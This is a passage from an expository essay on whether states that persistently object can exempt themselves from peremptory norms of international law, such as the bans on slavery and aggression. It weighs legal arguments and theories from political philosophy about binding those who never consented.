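The third US claim concerned a much less grave matter. Grand River, a Canadian tobacco company with many Native American shareholders and employees, brought an arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to challenge measures that US states had taken as part of a settlement with cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. It argued, among other things, that custom required the United States to consult indigenous people before passing laws that would substantially affect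 them.

The US government answered in 2008 that too little practice supported such a duty, and that in any case it had "clearly and consistently" rejected the duty. Its record gave the second claim reasonable support. It was one of four states to vote against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007, when 143 voted in favour, and it had not joined the main treaty on the subject.

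Green reads the tribunal's final award, issued in January 2011, as strongly implying that customary international law includes some duty to consult indigenous peoples. But the tribunal held that any such duty did not extend to individual investors. It rejected the argument on that ground and said nothing about persistent objection.

Some scholars, including Holning Lau and Louis Henkin, hold that states cannot persistently object to any human rights norm, whether or not it is peremptory. Green argues that if they were right, we would expect the tribunal at least to have mentioned the American claim, and academics to have protested. This argument seems to put too much weight on silence, since tribunals often leave out points they do not need. *Domingues* is better evidence against Lau and Henkin. The ban on executing juveniles is certainly a human rights norm, and if that alone defeated an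 objection, the Commission would not have needed to call it peremptory.

Lau defends the broader view by arguing that states consented in advance. A state that takes part in the human rights system, for example by joining its main treaties, supposedly accepts that all human rights norms are universal, including future ones. Green calls this nonsense, because it would also make every reservation to a human rights treaty impermissible and oblige states to join each new treaty as soon as it opened. Green's reply is convincing, since states that vote for one human rights declaration do not usually think they have given up the right to disagree about the next.

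Even where the law allows a state to object, it can be hard to keep objecting. Australia also voted against the 2007 declaration and was, in Green's view, a persistent objector to some indigenous rights, but it reversed its position in 2009 under political pressure. Green thinks it is no coincidence that the only state to claim the exemption in human rights cases was the world's only superpower.

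### The temptation to lengthen the list

If objection works against ordinary human rights norms but not against peremptory ones, anyone who wants to bind an objector has a reason to call the norm peremptory. Green thinks the Commission did so for this reason in *Domingues*, and that scholars have gone further. Adam Steinfeld, writing about nuclear weapons, treated all of international humanitarian law and environmental law as peremptory, which would make any objection by the nuclear powers ineffective. Lisa Tabassi argued that a customary ban on nuclear tests was peremptory and so bound India, Pakistan and North Korea. Green replied that state practice on a test ban was equivocal even as evidence of ordinary custom, so it could not amount to the near-universal acceptance that a peremptory norm needs.

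Judge Tanaka had taken an even broader view in his 1966 dissent in the *South West Africa* cases, where he suggested that the law protecting human rights as such belonged to jus cogens. This view is attractive when the objector is South Africa, but states disagree in good faith about many human rights, and few governments have ever accepted that every human right is one they cannot contract out of.

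Green considers the execution of juvenile offenders inexcusably wrong, but still thinks the Commission may have done more harm than good. Scholars and tribunals can call a norm peremptory, but states will not treat it as peremptory if they have not accepted it as such. The more often this happens, the less the label means, and the more easily critics can say that a peremptory norm is just a rule that somebody feels strongly about.

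An early ruling that a norm is peremptory may help persuade states to accept it, and most states now accept norms that once looked like wishful thinking. A tribunal that waited for proof of near-universal acceptance would also rarely help a prisoner facing execution. But a tribunal can often help the prisoner by relying on a treaty the state has joined or on a lapse in the state's record of objecting, and neither requires a claim about what almost every government believes. If it declares a norm peremptory without evidence of near-universal acceptance, the next government to object to the ban on torture can cite that ruling to cast doubt on the ban's peremptory status, which is better supported.

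## The arguments for the limit, premise by premise

In *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2018), Dire Tladi, who led the ILC's work on the subject, found no practice supporting an exemption from a peremptory norm. Because there are so few cases on either side, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Tladi started from the position that peremptory norms bind every state, so an exemption would need clear and unequivocal practice behind it. Someone who started from the ordinary law of custom, where a timely objection works, could ask for equally clear practice to remove the exemption, and *Domingues* is about the only decision that would count as such practice. Defending the limit therefore requires an argument about the nature or purpose of peremptory norms.

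Suppose Arcadia, the invented state from the crossbow example, objected to the ban on slavery while it was still forming and has objected consistently ever since. Why would the ban bind Arcadia?

### No derogation

One answer is that an exemption would contradict the definition of a peremptory norm:

1. A peremptory norm allows no derogation.
2. A state that exempts itself from a norm by persistently objecting derogates from it.
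3. So no state can exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting.

Tladi relied on this argument, and Green thinks it matches intuition, since derogation is the whole point of the persistent objector rule.

But the second premise is doubtful. Under Article 53, states derogate from a rule by agreeing to depart from it when it would otherwise apply between them, as a landlord and tenant might agree to waive a clause in a lease. Arcadia acted alone, and the ban never applied to it, so it is more like a neighbour who refused to sign any lease.

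Defenders can answer the point about acting alone. In its work on treaty reservations, the ILC took the view that the rule against derogation covers "all legal acts, including unilateral acts". Tladi thought it would make little sense if a state could take on an obligation by declaration that it could not take on by treaty. If Arcadia publicly promised a neighbour that it would return escaped slaves, the promise would be void even though Arcadia made it alone. This doesn't address Arcadia's other point, that it was never bound.

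A better reply draws an analogy with treaties. Suppose two other states agreed, when the ban was still ordinary custom, not to apply it between themselves. Their agreement was valid, but under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention it ends once the norm becomes peremptory. It would be strange if a negotiated exemption ended while one that Arcadia had claimed for itself survived. The analogy is a good reason to treat the two exemptions alike, but Arcadia can reply that it never accepted the ban at all, whereas the treaty partners had accepted it towards everyone else.

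The argument would be conclusive if states had accepted that these norms allow neither derogation nor exemption. Article 53 mentions only derogation, so the argument's defenders would need evidence that states also accepted the ban on exemption, and could no longer rely on the definition alone.

### Rank

Cyprus took a different route in 2022 when it relied on the superior rank of peremptory norms. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

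1. A peremptory norm prevails over any lower rule that conflicts with it.
2. The persistent objector rule is ordinary custom, so it ranks lower.
3. The persistent objector rule conflicts with the ban on slavery if it exempts Arcadia from the ban.
4. So the ban prevails, and Arcadia has no exemption.

Courts support the first premise. In decisions Tladi collected, a US federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that jus cogens norms prevail over both custom and treaties, and the European Court of Human Rights and Argentina's Supreme Court took much the same view. The scholar Kawasaki doubted that custom could conflict with a peremptory norm, because custom is an accumulation of practice, not a legal act that could be invalid. Tladi replied that the accumulation produces a rule, and that a rule can conflict with another rule whatever its origin.

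The third premise is weaker. The persistent objector rule determines which states a customary rule binds, without itself permitting slavery. In the same way, a city's boundary determines where its parking rules apply without conflicting with them.

The ICJ drew a similar distinction in *Germany v. Italy* (2012), after Italian courts allowed claims against Germany over Second World War crimes. The Court held that a state's immunity from foreign courts does not conflict with the peremptory norms the state allegedly broke, because immunity concerns only whether those courts may hear the case.

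That judgment helps Arcadia less than it might seem to, because immunity left Germany's duties intact and limited only where victims could sue, whereas Arcadia's exemption would remove the duty itself. If the ban on slavery covers every state, a rule that exempts one state does conflict with it. But Arcadia disputes that the ban covers every state.

The higher rank of peremptory norms is not an independent argument for the limit either. In Opinio Juris' *YJIL Symposium* (2009), an online debate among international lawyers, Orakhelashvili argued that peremptory norms take priority because they allow no derogation. On that view, anyone who doubts whether Arcadia is derogating from the ban must also doubt whether the ban outranks Arcadia's exemption.

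### Binding on everyone

The argument from universality is the shortest:

1. Peremptory norms bind every state.
2. Arcadia is a state.
3. So peremptory norms bind Arcadia.

No one who doubts the conclusion will accept the first premise, so its defenders need to support it separately. They might argue that a peremptory norm must be a norm of general international law, and that general international law has equal force for all. But the twelve-mile limit on territorial seas also became general international law, and most lawyers accept that a state could have exempted itself from that limit. So the fact that peremptory norms are general can't by itself rule out objectors.

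Courts have also described these norms as universal, as when a US federal appeals court called them "norms so universally accepted that all States are deemed to be bound by them" in *Belhas v. Ya'alon* (2008), a case Tladi cited. Wide acceptance is at least a reason, and a good one for presuming that a silent state agrees, but it is a weaker reason to bind a state that has openly refused for decades.

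The ILC's commentary gives a different reason. As the Philippine scholar Rommel Casis notes in *Conclusions and Questions*, it derives universal application from the fact that peremptory norms allow no derogation. This is circular, because the argument about derogation worked only if the norm already bound Arcadia. Together, the arguments from definition, rank and universality show that the limit is part of a coherent account of peremptory norms. But Arcadia can reject all three by denying that the ban ever applied to it, and none of them gives it a reason to accept that it did.

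### One state against the rest

Other defenders of the limit argue from what an exemption would do:

1. Nearly all states accept peremptory norms as too important to set aside.
2. No single state should be able to defeat a norm of that kind.
3. If a persistent objector were exempt, a single state could defeat it.
4. So persistent objectors should not be exempt.

Green reports that lawyers use the worry about a veto to explain why a norm can become peremptory without every state's acceptance. One writer, J. Brock McClane, argued that acceptance must be universal. If that were the law, Arcadia would have a real veto, because it could prevent the ban on slavery from becoming peremptory for anyone.

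An exemption has no such effect, because the other 192 states would still have to obey the ban, and none of them could make a valid treaty to supply Arcadia with slaves. The third premise is therefore false for most purposes. The argument justifies letting a very large majority create a peremptory norm, but it does not show that the norm must bind the minority.

The argument does better with norms that a single exempt state could make worthless to somebody. If Arcadia were exempt from the ban on aggression, other states' compliance would be little comfort to its neighbour. If it were exempt from the ban on slavery, the people it enslaved would not benefit from the absence of slavery abroad. By contrast, if it were exempt from a rule on fishing zones, its neighbours would lose some fish. These examples show that some exemptions are wrong because of what would happen to particular people, but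 that does not have much to do with a majority getting its way.

### The people a norm protects

Those people can be the basis of an argument of their own:

1. Peremptory norms protect people from grave harm by their own state or by another.
2. A government that objects to such a norm speaks for itself, and not for the people it would harm.
3. Nobody can cancel a protection that exists for someone else by refusing to respect it.
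4. So a government's objection cannot cancel the protection.

Tladi made a similar point in October 2022, telling governments that jus cogens "is a weapon of the weak" against the powerful and privileged, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Debate Draft Texts on Protection of Environment*.

A defender of Arcadia will attack the second premise. International law normally lets a government speak for its people, including those who voted against it or could not vote. If a government can accept duties on their behalf, it should be able to refuse duties too. This is generally true, but people rightly distrust a representative whose own interests are at stake. A lawyer, for example, cannot waive a client's right to sue the lawyer. Arcadia's government has a similar conflict of interest when it claims to be free to enslave people, because it is claiming a power over the people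 it says it represents.

The third premise is harder to defend because it assumes that a protection already exists. Arcadia will say that the ban never applied in its territory, so its objection cancels no protection there. The people it enslaves would have a moral claim to freedom, but Marshall conceded that the captives of the *Antelope* had such a claim and still treated the slave trade as lawful.

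So the argument cannot explain by itself why the law binds Arcadia. But it doesn't have to if custom can bind states that never agreed to it, as it binds new states and many of those that merely kept quiet. The exemption is then a concession that other states make out of respect for disagreement, and the argument gives them a reason to withhold it, because other people would lose their freedom or their lives as a result. Arcadia would have to show that respect for its government's opinion outweighs that harm, which seems hopeless.

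### Aggression and self-determination

Slavery, torture and genocide are easy cases for this argument. The ban on aggression seems to be one too, because the people under attack usually live in another country, and the attacking government has never claimed to represent them. The ban also protects states, and a state can give up some of that protection, for example by inviting foreign troops in, so that their arrival is not an invasion. But an aggressor cannot give up that protection on the potential victim's behalf.

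However, many ordinary rules also protect other countries. A state that objects to a wider fishing zone takes fish from foreign crews who did not agree to lose them. If harm to outsiders were enough to defeat a persistent objection, hardly any would survive. The argument therefore needs the word "grave" in its first premise, and a court would have to judge how grave a harm is. That would be easy for an invasion but could be hard for a brief border clash. Green has elsewhere questioned whether even the prohibition of the use of force, which is broader than the ban on aggression, is peremptory.

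Self-determination fits the argument surprisingly well. The right belongs to a people, and in a colony the objecting government rules that people without its agreement. A colonial power can hardly refuse the right on the colony's behalf when its authority to speak for the colony is what is in dispute. Governments seem to take this right seriously. According to the Permanent Mission of Armenia (2022), some 62 states said the right was peremptory in the ICJ's advisory proceedings on the Chagos Archipelago, and none expressly denied it. In its 2019 opinion, the Court confirmed that the duty to respect the right is owed to all states but did not address whether the right is peremptory.

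The position is less clear outside colonies. Suppose a region of Arcadia wants independence, but 40 percent of its residents want to stay. The central government represents those residents too, and may be speaking for them when it objects to a right of secession. It is also uncertain who counts as the people. The victims argument therefore supports the right's peremptory status much more strongly for a colony than for a province.

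### Every human right

All human rights protect people from states, so the argument could abolish persistent objection throughout human rights law. Lau would accept something close to that. In *Rethinking the Persistent Objector Doctrine in International Human Rights Law* (2005), Lau argued that restricting the persistent objector rule for human rights would not unduly harm either of its two functions, preserving consent and promoting foreseeability. Lau would let a state accused of violating human rights rely on its objection only if there was a real issue about whether the custom had matured into law.

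Lau seems right about foreseeability, since a new duty can hardly surprise a state that has protested against it for years. The claim about consent is less convincing because it depends on Lau's theory that states agreed in advance to all human rights. David Bederman, whom Green quotes, thought it would be "folly" to replace custom's basis in what states actually accept with a new theory of natural law.

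Green lists Lynn Loschin with Lau among the writers who think objecting should not exempt a state from human rights norms. But Loschin warned that binding a state to a non-peremptory human right it has consistently objected to could do more harm than good. Preventing states from opting out while a norm is emerging could delay the right, presumably because an objecting state would fight the norm instead of standing aside.

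The scholar Christiana Ochoa asked why the law should prevent states from opting out of the rule against slavery but not a rule against child labour. Green gives two answers. The first is that only objections to ordinary norms have lasted, which describes the difference without justifying it. The second is that few human rights norms have the near-universal acceptance that peremptory status requires.

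Near-universal acceptance matters because governments can be wrong about what people are owed. If almost every state, from every region and legal tradition, accepts that a norm allows no exceptions, the lone objector is unlikely to have noticed something the others missed. Respect for disagreement counts for more with a duty to consult indigenous peoples before passing laws, because governments disagree far more about that duty and some of the people affected may side with the objecting government.

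This distinction is usable but uncomfortable. Before 2005, girls in Mauritania were harmed by their government's refusal to criminalise genital mutilation, and their injuries were just as grave even though the norm against the practice was not peremptory. Anyone who accepts the victims argument should probably regard exemptions from ordinary human rights as an unwelcome result of uncertainty about which rights states have accepted, not as something the objector deserves.

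### The state as trustee

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent base peremptory norms on the nature of government. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee, who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, argued that states are fiduciaries for everyone subject to their power:

1. Someone who holds discretionary power over a vulnerable person's interests, which that person cannot exercise herself, must use it on her behalf.
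2. This duty does not depend on an agreement. Kant argued that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without asking and the children cannot survive alone.
3. States make laws, enforce them and judge disputes. Private people are not entitled to do these things and are vulnerable to those who do.
4. So every state is a fiduciary for the people under its power, and has authority to govern only on their behalf.
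5. Respect for peremptory norms is part of the minimum content of that duty.
6. So a state cannot use its sovereignty as a reason to reject those norms.

Slavery illustrates the fifth step. A fiduciary state must treat each person as capable of holding rights. A slave has no rights, so a government that supports slavery cannot be governing on the slave's behalf.

On this theory, Arcadia objects as a sovereign, but its sovereignty does not include the power to decide that some of its people have no rights. The ban applies whether or not Arcadia accepts it, because the duty comes with sovereign power. Similarly, a trustee who says she rejects her duties is still bound by them as long as she controls the money.

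Criddle and Fox-Decent also offer a way to keep ordinary human rights off the list. They borrow formal tests from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. A peremptory norm must be general, public, clear, feasible, consistent with similar norms, fairly stable and not retroactive. It must also serve the people rather than officials, treat people even-handedly and respect their legitimate interests. Most human rights pass all these tests, so Criddle and Fox-Decent also require the norm to be indispensable either to everyone's fundamental and equal security or to the rule of law.

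The theory's results only partly match the usual lists. Bans on genocide, slavery and torture qualify. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a ban on public corruption does too, although it is not among the ILC's eight examples. The ban on piracy does not qualify, because pirates are private criminals and the theory concerns limits on states. Ochoa, however, described the norm against piracy as generally agreed to be jus cogens.

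None of these tests depends on whether states have accepted the norm. If acceptance is unnecessary, the theory explains why Arcadia's refusal doesn't matter, but it also implies that other states' agreement doesn't matter. The theory is better at explaining why states ought to treat certain norms as peremptory than at identifying which norms they do treat that way.

Readers of Criddle and Fox-Decent's summary raised other objections. Patrick O'Donnell doubted that Lockeans, libertarians or philosophical anarchists would accept the comparison between governing citizens and raising children. That may make the theory less persuasive, but the third step also works for adults, who are at the mercy of police and courts whether or not they resemble children. John Dehn thought the theory fully supported only limits on how a state treats people within it. This objection is more damaging, because aggression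 harms people whom the aggressor does not govern, at least before its army arrives. The full article argued that the fiduciary principle may also underlie international law's authority to distribute sovereignty among states, since human dignity is at stake there too. Dehn thought the analogy could not support that claim, which does seem far removed from Kant's argument about parents.

### What people would choose

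A contractarian theory justifies rules by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own position in society, so that nobody could favour themselves. In *Political Constructivism and Reasoning About Peremptory Norms of International Law* (2011), Daniel Costelloe adapted Rawls's method to international law:

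1. States and cultures disagree about values, so no single moral tradition can settle which norms are fundamental to all of them.
2. A fair procedure would place the parties as equals and have them choose principles from an impartial point of view.
3. Everyone can accept principles chosen in that way.
4. So a norm is fundamental to the international community if it protects such a principle.

The choice of parties matters a great deal. In Rawls's own international version, the parties represent peoples. Costelloe suggested that a "cosmopolitan" version, in which they represent individuals, may be more suitable.

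In Arcadia's case, a person who did not know whether she would be born a slave or a slave owner would not let governments exempt themselves from the ban on slavery. Representatives of governments would be more tempted to keep an exemption, because they would not be slaves whichever state they represented. The contractarian argument therefore supports the limit most clearly when it is based on the interests of the same people as the victims argument.

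The legal scholar David Luban has argued that humanity is not a political community, which would make an agreement on its behalf look artificial. Costelloe answered that diversity does not rule out a political community, and gave the United States as an example. But the United States has a common government, which humanity lacks. Costelloe offered the method only to explain what "fundamental" means, not as a full account of peremptory norms. It can show that the ban on slavery deserves protection from objectors, but not that the law provides that protection.

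### The case for consent

Some lawyers think that no such theory can replace a state's agreement. Green names Antonio Cassese and Rafael Nieto-Navia among the few writers who criticise the limit for eroding a state's sovereign right to consent, and cites Gennady Danilenko on the tension between voluntarism and letting a large majority decide. Weil was among those who had doubts about peremptory norms in general. In the debate of October 2022, the United Nations recorded Russia's view that an international obligation cannot arise against a state's will. The reasoning is simple:

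1. A state is bound only by law to which it has consented.
2. A persistent objector has not consented to the norm.
3. So the norm does not bind it, even if it is peremptory.

The usual reply is to accept the first premise and dispute the second. States adopted Article 53, which lets states as a whole make a norm peremptory. By consenting to that procedure, a state arguably consented to its results, just as a club member who accepts majority voting has to pay a higher fee even after voting against it.

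This reply has some force against a state that joined the Vienna Convention, but none against Türkiye, which stayed out partly because of Article 53. Even the parties agreed only that peremptory norms would invalidate their treaties, and they may have assumed that objectors would keep their exemptions.

A deeper difficulty is that the justification from consent may be circular. Casis reports that Dan Dubois takes this view, and quotes Dinah Shelton's description of peremptory norms as "a consensual process with a non-consensual result". Anyone who relies on consent must explain why consent to a procedure should bind a state that rejects the outcome. If they answer that states consented to that principle too, the same question arises about the earlier consent. If they answer that the principle binds states anyway, then something other than consent is binding them.

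Consent therefore cannot support the limit, but it does not rule it out either, because custom already binds new states and states that disagreed silently, without their agreement. Anyone who argues that Arcadia is exempt because it did not consent should exempt those states too, and few governments want custom to be that weak.

### Moral law

The Permanent Mission of Armenia told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2022 that it was "ahistorical" to think peremptory norms had ever rested on state consent. It argued that the ILC's test is so strict that the norms on the ILC's own list would have failed it when first proposed as peremptory. It said that courts and the ILC had taken the lead, rather than states. Armenia concluded that these norms rest on moral law, and quoted the ICJ's 1951 opinion that genocide is "contrary to moral law".

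Armenia is probably right about the history, but its conclusion does not follow. Courts may have called some norms peremptory too early, and states may have made the courts right by accepting those norms afterwards. Armenia also accused the ILC of inconsistency. It said the ILC refused to apply the persistent objector rule to peremptory norms, yet also said that a peremptory norm cannot be invoked against a state that keeps objecting. Armenia seems to have misread the ILC, which says that continued objection protects a state only from ordinary custom.

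The Holy See, which takes part in UN debates as an observer, also traces peremptory norms to natural law, but it came close to the opposite conclusion about objectors. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2022), Caccia asked why anyone should disregard a persistent objector's views, and who would decide that a majority was large or representative enough. He argued that letting a self-proclaimed majority make peremptory norms by ignoring the minority would call the sovereign equality of states into question. He wanted to reserve the concept for principles that all states truly share. Armenia, by contrast, thought the ILC's threshold was too high, although it too believed that these norms come from morality.

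Their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on moral law alone. Governments that agree morality is binding can still disagree about what it requires and who may announce it. Green describes peremptory norms as, ideally, "natural law rules under careful positivist guard". On that view, requiring near-universal acceptance protects states from being bound by someone else's private morality and keeps out norms that people merely wish were peremptory.

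The victims argument fits this description best. No other argument both gives Arcadia's government a reason it has not already rejected and avoids relying on a theory of what states are or what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. It still depends on the rest of the law for a norm that binds states without their individual consent, and on near-universal acceptance to show that the objector's disagreement deserves little weight. The fiduciary theory could work without that acceptance, but only for those who agree that governments are trustees, and a government that keeps slaves is unlikely to agree.

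## When it is legitimate to bind someone who did not agree

The victims argument explains why other states should not exempt a government that keeps slaves, but it assumes that a rule can bind someone who never agreed to it. Political philosophers have argued about that assumption for centuries, mostly with individuals and their governments in mind.

Suppose ten towns share a river valley and have no government above them. Nine have proposed a rule that nobody in the valley may enslave anyone, with a common court to interpret it and a guard to enforce it. The tenth, Northam, keeps slaves. It refused the rule when the others proposed it and has publicly repeated its refusal every year since.

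Northam might deny that it has a duty not to enslave people. It might accept the duty but deny that the other towns may enforce it. Or it might deny that their court may define slavery, for example by deciding whether a labourer who must work off a debt for seven years is a slave. Northam could lose on one of these points and still have a good case on another.

### Consent that Northam never gave

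A person gives *actual consent* by agreeing, in words or by an act such as signing. *Tacit consent* is agreement that others infer from conduct, usually from someone staying in a country and living under its laws. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that a person never gave but would have given under certain conditions, such as being impartial.

Northam has not actually consented. The nine towns might claim it consented tacitly, since its people have stayed in the valley and use the common roads. The Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected this inference in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that staying implies consent only if people believe allegiance is their choice, and most people thought they owed it by birth. Many also had no real chance to leave. Hume compared a poor peasant who knows no foreign language to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's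 authority only by jumping into the sea.

Hume's peasants did not think they had consented, because they believed they already owed obedience, whereas Northam denies consenting because it believes it is free. We cannot infer consent in either case. Although silence may be weak evidence of agreement, Northam's open refusal is evidence against it.

Hume thought people could have a duty to obey a government without having consented to it. If they should obey because they promised to, we can ask why they should keep promises. His answer was that society could not function otherwise, which is also a reason to obey the government, whether or not anyone promised. He called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought governments had hardly ever been founded on it.

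This argument helps the nine towns less than they might hope, because it supports having a common court in the valley but not necessarily one that forbids slavery. Societies with slaves, including Athens, which Hume discussed, have functioned for centuries. Hume also treated general opinion as the final standard in moral questions, and in 1748 many people accepted slavery.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund distinguishes two forms of hypothetical consent. When a patient is in a coma, doctors ask what she would have chosen, given her own beliefs and wishes. Social contract theorists more often ask what any rational or moral person would choose. The doctors' method cannot help the nine towns, because everyone knows what Northam wants. The towns can use the theorists' method, since any impartial person would accept a ban on slavery, but then they are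 arguing about the merits of the ban, and Northam's own will plays no part.

### A good rule and a right to rule

A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that an institution's merits cannot give it authority over anyone. A state is *justified* if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. It is *legitimate* towards a particular person if it has the exclusive right to impose duties on her, to have her obey them and to force her if she does not. An insurance company is not entitled to sign people up against their will and bill them, even if it is efficient, charitable and good value. Simmons thinks the same is true of states, which generally need a person's free consent to be legitimate towards her. On this view, no existing state is legitimate towards even a majority of its subjects.

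Northam might welcome this but would gain very little from it. Simmons holds that people have some duties without agreeing to them, including the duty not to harm others directly, and that anyone may enforce at least the clearest of these. Anyone may restrain a would-be rapist, and even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists. The same must apply to slavery, so the nine towns, or even a passing stranger, may stop Northam from enslaving people.

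But they may not give Northam new duties. They cannot tax it to pay for the guard, or require it to treat a seven-year debt as slavery just because their court has said so. If Northam's view of such debts is wrong, it has a duty to change its practice, but the court's ruling does not create that duty.

Simmons allows one important exception. People would have to accept a state's authority if that were the only way to fulfil some other moral duty. He doubts that this often happens, because people can usually respect others' rights and help the needy without joining a state.

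### When refusing is wrong

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, argues that philosophers who think authority requires actual consent treat consent and refusal differently. They agree that some consent is void, such as consent given at gunpoint, and most would also say that nobody can become a slave by agreeing to it, however sincerely. Yet they treat refusal as always effective, whatever the reasons for it. Estlund suggests that refusal can be void too. If it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, in some cases the refusal has no effect, and the authority exists just as if the person had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*.

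In the main example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. Estlund finds it implausible that Joe can escape a duty to obey her by being despicable. The duty is also more than one of following good advice. If she tells him to fetch bandages, and he correctly thinks that securing fresh water is more urgent, he should normally still fetch the bandages.

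Estlund's argument applies even if nobody asked for consent. If Joe would have been wrong to refuse, he has the same duty whether or not the attendant asked him to agree. A town founded in the valley after the nine had set up their court would be in the same position, much as new states are bound by existing custom.

One objection is that normative consent only restates the duty not to enslave people. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made a general version of this objection in 1990, arguing that what matters is whatever makes a thing worthy of consent, not the fact that someone would consent to it. Estlund replies that these underlying facts explain why a person ought to consent, and that the authority exists because the person ought to consent, so the facts need not create it directly. For example, if a driver asks a passenger to follow instructions about looking after the car, it would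 be rude to refuse even if the driver has no authority yet.

The objection succeeds for the ban itself. Northam would be wrong to refuse the ban because slavery is wrong. That alone gives Northam a duty not to keep slaves, so the claim that it ought to have agreed adds nothing.

Estlund's idea is more useful when applied to the court. Northam has no natural duty to treat seven-year debts exactly as this court does. But if it would be wrong to refuse a competent and fair court, the court's rulings bind Northam, including some mistaken ones. Northam might, however, have decent reasons to refuse the court even though it has none to refuse the ban. Perhaps the nine towns appoint all the judges, or the judges tend to find slavery wherever Northam sells its grain more cheaply than its neighbours. Refusing the court would then not be wrong, and Northam's refusal would stand.

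Estlund also accepts that a wrongful refusal often remains valid. If a man has often borrowed a friend's car and then unfairly refuses to lend his own, the friend may not simply take it, and a refusal of sex is always valid, even if it breaks a promise. But a roommate who never lets anyone play music eventually loses the right to object. Estlund offers no general test for distinguishing these cases, but suggests that people have a stronger interest in being free from interference than in being free from duties. A void refusal of authority creates a duty to obey but does not permit anyone to use force. So even if the court's rulings bind Northam, the guard needs a separate justification to march in.

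In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund calls the missing test an important unanswered question. William Edmundson (2011) argued that normative consent shares too few of the virtues of real consent to explain why citizens should obey a state.

### Kant and the neighbours

Immanuel Kant thought that people have a duty to leave the *state of nature*, a condition in which they live without common laws or courts. Jeremy Waldron (1993) sets out Kant's argument in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*. People who cannot avoid living side by side are bound to come into conflict over land and other resources, even if they are good-natured, because each will do "what seems just and good to him". Someone who claims a piece of land may therefore compel the neighbours who dispute the claim to join in setting up a common legal order. According to Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*,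 people must then let a legislature and a judge decide what is right instead of relying on their own judgment.

For Kant, Northam's refusal fails on all three points. Every person has an innate right to freedom, so Northam has a duty not to enslave anyone. Its neighbours may compel it to accept common laws, and the common court then decides what those laws require. The argument is strongest on this last point, because neighbours cannot always let each other act on their own opinions. If a woman escapes from Northam and swims across the river, the town on the other side has to decide whether to protect her or send her back.

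Simmons finds two gaps in Kant's argument. First, if most people already live securely under common laws, an outsider who respects their rights is only a minor threat to them. Second, a duty to join some legal order does not by itself require joining a particular one. Northam cannot use the first point because it does not respect people's rights, but it can use the second by offering to join a court with judges from outside the valley.

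This reasoning may not apply to states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that states had no right to force each other into a common state, partly because each already had a lawful constitution, and he proposed a voluntary federation instead. But a state that keeps slaves has no lawful relationship with them, so its constitution is a poor reason not to coerce it.

### Just institutions

John Rawls proposed a natural duty of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which requires everyone to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not they have agreed to. Simmons objected to the word "apply". Even if a rebel movement passes just laws for a whole country, those laws do not seem to bind people who never accepted the rebels.

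Waldron answers by distinguishing insiders from outsiders. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children does not have to give a slice to the child next door, because he is settling only his own children's claims. Similarly, New Zealand's courts exist mainly to settle claims among people in New Zealand, who are insiders and have to accept the courts' decisions. Outsiders only have to avoid undermining the courts. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour. Waldron argues that French officials were wrong to obstruct the investigation, even though they owed New Zealand no allegiance.

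As an outsider, Northam must not bribe witnesses in the common court or hide kidnappers from the other towns, and as an insider it must also accept the court's rulings about its own labourers. The nine towns cannot make Northam an insider merely by naming it in their rule. But Waldron follows Kant in thinking that a legal order should include those whose conflicts must be settled for people to share resources peacefully. Northam shares a river and a border with its neighbours, so it is probably an insider. The case for including its slaves is even stronger, because they need the court most.

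Waldron's argument applies only to institutions that are just, so Northam could still object that the court is biased, but not merely that it never agreed to the court.

### Fair play

Another argument relies on the principle of fair play, under which people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share to support it. Northam's citizens can travel through the nine towns without fear of being enslaved, because the people there obey the ban. It seems unfair for Northam to enjoy this safety while refusing to offer it to anyone else.

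Northam could answer that it never asked for the benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a public address system. Nozick argued that someone who has enjoyed listening all year does not have to give up a day to run it. Northam might even renounce the benefit and tell the other towns that they may enslave any of its citizens they capture.

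Critics of fair play think the real reason to contribute to such schemes is often a natural duty to provide others with essential benefits. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies that these critics ignore the need to make a fair return for benefits received. That may be right about taxes, and Northam's merchants should perhaps help pay for a guard that keeps the roads safe. But fair play gives the wrong reason for freeing slaves. It would make Northam's duty a debt to the other towns, but Northam has wronged the slaves, who get nothing from the scheme.

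### Nozick's independents

Nozick also asked how far an organisation may go in controlling people who never joined it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People without a state hire associations to protect their rights, and one association becomes dominant in a territory.
2. A few people, the *independents*, never join and enforce their own rights, for example by punishing anyone they think has robbed them.
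3. They may punish the wrong person, or punish too harshly. Anyone may resist punishment by a method that is unreliable or unfair, or that they have no good reason to trust.
4. The dominant association may resist on behalf of its clients, so it may prohibit independents from using such methods against them.
5. This leaves the independents less able to protect themselves, although some of them might never have harmed an innocent person. The association has to compensate them for that disadvantage.

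Nozick compared the independents to a driver with epilepsy. Other people may forbid her to drive because of the risk, but they should compensate her, for example by helping with taxi fares, since she might never have had an accident. The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them in disputes with the association's clients. The association may charge for this protection, but it has to deduct the cost of the disadvantage it imposed. It does not have to intervene in disputes between independents.

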